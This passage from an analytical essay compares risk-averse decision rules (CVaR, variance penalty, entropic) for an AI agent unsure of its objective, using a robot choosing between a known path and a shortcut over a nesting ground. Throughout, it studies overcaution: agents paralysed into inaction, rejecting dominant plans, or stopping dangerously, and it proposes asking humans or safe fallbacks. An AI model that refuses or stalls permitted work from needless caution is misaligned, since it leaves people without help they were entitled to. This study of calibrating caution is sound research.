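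Rules that lead to the same choice in one decision can lead to different choices in another. If a designer sets α at 0.67, the variance weight at 0.014 and θ at 0.022, all three rules are indifferent between the two routes. If the disaster then becomes ten times as bad, at −300, and a tenth as likely, the shortcut's expected score is 6.9. Under CVaR the shortcut is worth 5.4, so the robot crosses. It doesn't cross under the other two rules, because the shortcut is worth about −6 with the variance penalty and about −95 with the entropic rule.

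The entropic rule reacts so strongly because its weights grow exponentially with the size of the loss. That is useful if the designer trusts the number −300. But ordinary comparisons can barely distinguish a score of −30 from one of −300, so with learned rewards the rule depends most on the least well-supported number. CVaR is less sensitive to that number, so it seems preferable when the losses are guesses.

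Even at this mild setting, the variance penalty still has the known defect of rejecting some plans that do better under every candidate. Suppose the robot could walk a different route, on which it would find injured birds and report them. This scores 1 under H1 and 101 under H2, with an expected score of 11 and a variance of 900. With a weight of 0.014, the penalty is about 12.5, which exceeds the expected score, so the robot would stay still.

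### Setting the level from evidence

The most direct way to choose α is to ask how wrong the posterior could be. CVaR at level α protects against probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to 1/α, so a designer who expects errors of up to a factor of two can set α at 0.5. Nobody knows the size of the error either, but this question is easier because the designer doesn't need an exact answer. The robot should avoid the shortcut if its probability for H2 could be too low by a factor of 1.5, which is plausible for a number that came mostly from a prior. If H2 had a probability of 0.01, that number would have to be too low by a factor of 15 to justify avoiding the shortcut, and the designer might reasonably let the robot cross.

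Hansen and Sargent use data to limit the size of the error the agent guards against, by asking how easily a statistician could distinguish the agent's own model from the pessimistic one that a given θ implies. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that the best statistical test picks the wrong model, if each is equally likely to be true. It is reasonable to guard against the pessimistic model when this probability is high, because the data can't rule that model out, but less so when it is low, because the data would have revealed the error.

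At θ = 0.022, the imaginary opponent in the entropic rule raises the probability of H2 from 0.10 to 0.21. Suppose a company has records of how many other communities minded about the birds. With records from 20 communities, the best test for telling a 10 percent rate from a 21 percent rate is wrong 25 percent of the time. This detection-error probability falls to 13 percent with 50 communities and about 6 percent with 100. A designer who wanted to guard against any model with a detection-error probability of at least 10 percent would accept this θ with 50 communities but consider it too cautious with 100.

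The designer still has to choose the 10 percent, though a conventional figure would carry over from one problem to another. A robot serving a single community has no such records, which is a bigger difficulty. Every comparison it has seen is equally likely under H1 and H2, so the test is wrong half the time for any θ, and the method places no limit on caution. The method is most useful to agents that have faced many similar cases, which are also the agents that need caution least.

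Another approach starts from a probability of harm that people are willing to tolerate, which is partly a value judgment they can make without knowing any statistics. In Cohen and Hutter's intuitive reading of their parameter β, an agent that is 99 percent pessimistic should act on a pattern in the world if its evidence makes it more than 99 percent sure the pattern is real. They suspect that people often miss patterns this clear, so such an agent could still outperform its human mentor. On this reading, an agent acts only if its confidence exceeds β, so a robot that is 90 percent sure of H1 will not act on it if β is 0.9 or higher.

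Setting a required confidence does not by itself limit harm, however, because the limit in Cohen and Hutter's theorem also depends on the prior probability of the true model and on that of a pessimistic copy of it. Nobody knows these two numbers, so a designer who starts with a tolerated probability of 5 percent still has to guess them to get β. In this case, the method mostly replaces uncertainty about β with uncertainty about the priors.

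Designers could also keep some human judgments out of the agent's training and choose the level that does best on them. If the test cases resemble the real ones, this measures what caution costs and what it prevents, so it is the method least open to the charge of replacing one guess with another. But several things can go wrong:

- *Disasters are rare.* If 1 percent of cases are disasters, a test with 100 cases has a 37 percent chance of including none. Caution will then look like pure waste.
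- *The agent's choices matter.* Zheng and Jin show that a guarantee has to cover the outcomes of the actions the agent actually chooses. Judgments about plans that people picked for other reasons may not do this.
- *Averages can hide failures.* The guarantees in their paper hold on average over all cases. If 5 percent of cases are unfamiliar, an agent could meet a 90 percent standard by being right 94.7 percent of the time in familiar cases and never in unfamiliar ones.

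Judgments about walks along the known path don't help to set α, because the robot would make the same choices among those walks however cautious it was. A judgment about the new terrain would help, but it is more useful as evidence about H1 and H2 than as a test of α. In the first section's example, one such judgment lowered the probability of H1 from 0.9 to about 0.3, and the robot would then avoid the shortcut without any risk aversion.

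### Whose attitude to risk?

An agent could instead take its level of caution from its user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes a *proxy agent*, which copies its user's attitude to risk, from an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose developer sets or limits its attitude to risk, perhaps to a small menu of options.

Copying an attitude requires measuring it, which is hard. In one common method, people choose repeatedly between a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize starts at 10 percent and rises by 10 percentage points with each choice. Someone neutral toward risk switches to the risky lottery at 50 percent, and a more risk-averse person switches later. Other methods give different results, and even the ranking of people from most to least cautious depends on the method.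 People are also more cautious with real money than with imaginary money.

Simply asking people how willing they are to take risks works better. Thomas Dohmen and others put this question to about 22,000 Germans, and the answers were a fairly reliable guide to their general tendency to take risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend sorting users into a few broad classes based on a rating from 0 to 10. A travel assistant might get the most cautious users to the airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest one hour before.

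If the developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk, Buchak would have the agent assume the most cautious attitude within reason. For example, a carpool driver whose seat belts are broken needs every passenger's permission to drive, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution also harms people, as when a financial planner invests too timidly and the client misses likely gains. Treating a missed gain as less serious than an equal loss is already risk-averse, so the principle assumes part of what it is meant to justify. The choice of which attitude to assume then depends on the developer's own attitude to risk.

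This is the clearest case of uncertainty about the objective becoming uncertainty about a parameter, here the user's attitude to risk. That attitude is part of what the user wants, so not knowing it leaves the agent uncertain about its objective. Buchak's principle is close to a worst-case rule over the possible attitudes, and like the original rule, it needs a justification.

These attitudes also concern chance in outcomes, not uncertainty about the objective. A dislike of missing flights belongs in every candidate reward function, but an agent can't use it to decide how careful to be when it isn't sure which city the traveler wants to visit. The difference matters when decisions repeat. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse one coin toss that pays $1,000 or costs $750 but would accept a hundred of them, so an agent that makes many similar choices has less reason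 to be risk-averse. If the robot crosses the old bridge 100 times and the risks are independent, its average score will probably be close to 6. But if it crosses the new terrain 100 times without learning anything, H2 is either true every time or false every time, so there is still a 10 percent chance of losing 3,000 points. Repetition spreads that risk only if the robot serves many communities whose wishes vary independently.

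### Ways out of inaction

The inaction objection is weaker when the agent can also ask, instead of only carrying out its plan or doing nothing. An extremely cautious robot may refuse to lose even the few points that asking takes. A moderately cautious one asks only when the answer is worth more than those points, so it doesn't bother people about every remote possibility. With H2 at 0.1 and α at 0.5, it would give up as much as 4.8 points for an answer. With H2 at 0.01, it would give up at most 0.68, so it crosses without asking if a question would lose it 1 point.

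Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor for help in the situation that would paralyze another agent. Cohen and Hutter can't say how soon it will stop needing help. In a general environment, an agent may fall into traps from which it can't recover, which rules out the usual limits on how much it loses while learning. A mentor who can be trusted to choose actions may still fail to notice that an agent's unfamiliar sequence of actions is leading to disaster, so it may be safer for the agent to ask what the mentor would do than to ask the mentor to approve its plan.

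When nobody is available to answer, the agent needs a fallback. Simeone describes "safe" actions, whose results are guaranteed in every state that fits the evidence, though they are not the best possible. In the robot's example, the known path is safe because it scores 4 under both hypotheses. Doing nothing is often not safe. A self-driving car that stops in a fast lane because its candidate objectives conflict has chosen one of the most dangerous options. It would do better to keep its distance and look for a place to pull over.

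A cautious agent moves toward its baseline as its candidate objectives disagree more, so designers should use the fallback as the baseline and change both when circumstances change. If a flood covers the known path, for example, the robot should stop treating a walk along it as the safe default.

Caution can also shrink as evidence accumulates. Simeone's margin of error for estimated probabilities is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent cases. With two hypotheses and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 0.15 after 100 cases, 0.047 after 1,000 and 0.015 after 10,000. If H2 stays true in a tenth of cases, the shortcut's worst expected score within this margin rises from 0.1 to 4.1 and then to 5.4. The robot would keep to the path after 100 cases and take the shortcut after 1,000.

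Whether caution should shrink like this depends on the reason for the caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes between ambiguity aversion, which applies when people can't assign sharp probabilities, and a tendency to give worse cases more weight even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence removes only the first reason. If a designer made the robot cautious because its posterior might be wrong, less caution is appropriate once the posterior deserves more trust.

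The evidence has to bear on the question the candidates disagree about, and comparisons between walks along the known path do not. If a designer lowered θ on a fixed schedule, or in proportion to the total data, the robot would eventually cross the nesting ground without having learned anything about how people feel about the birds.
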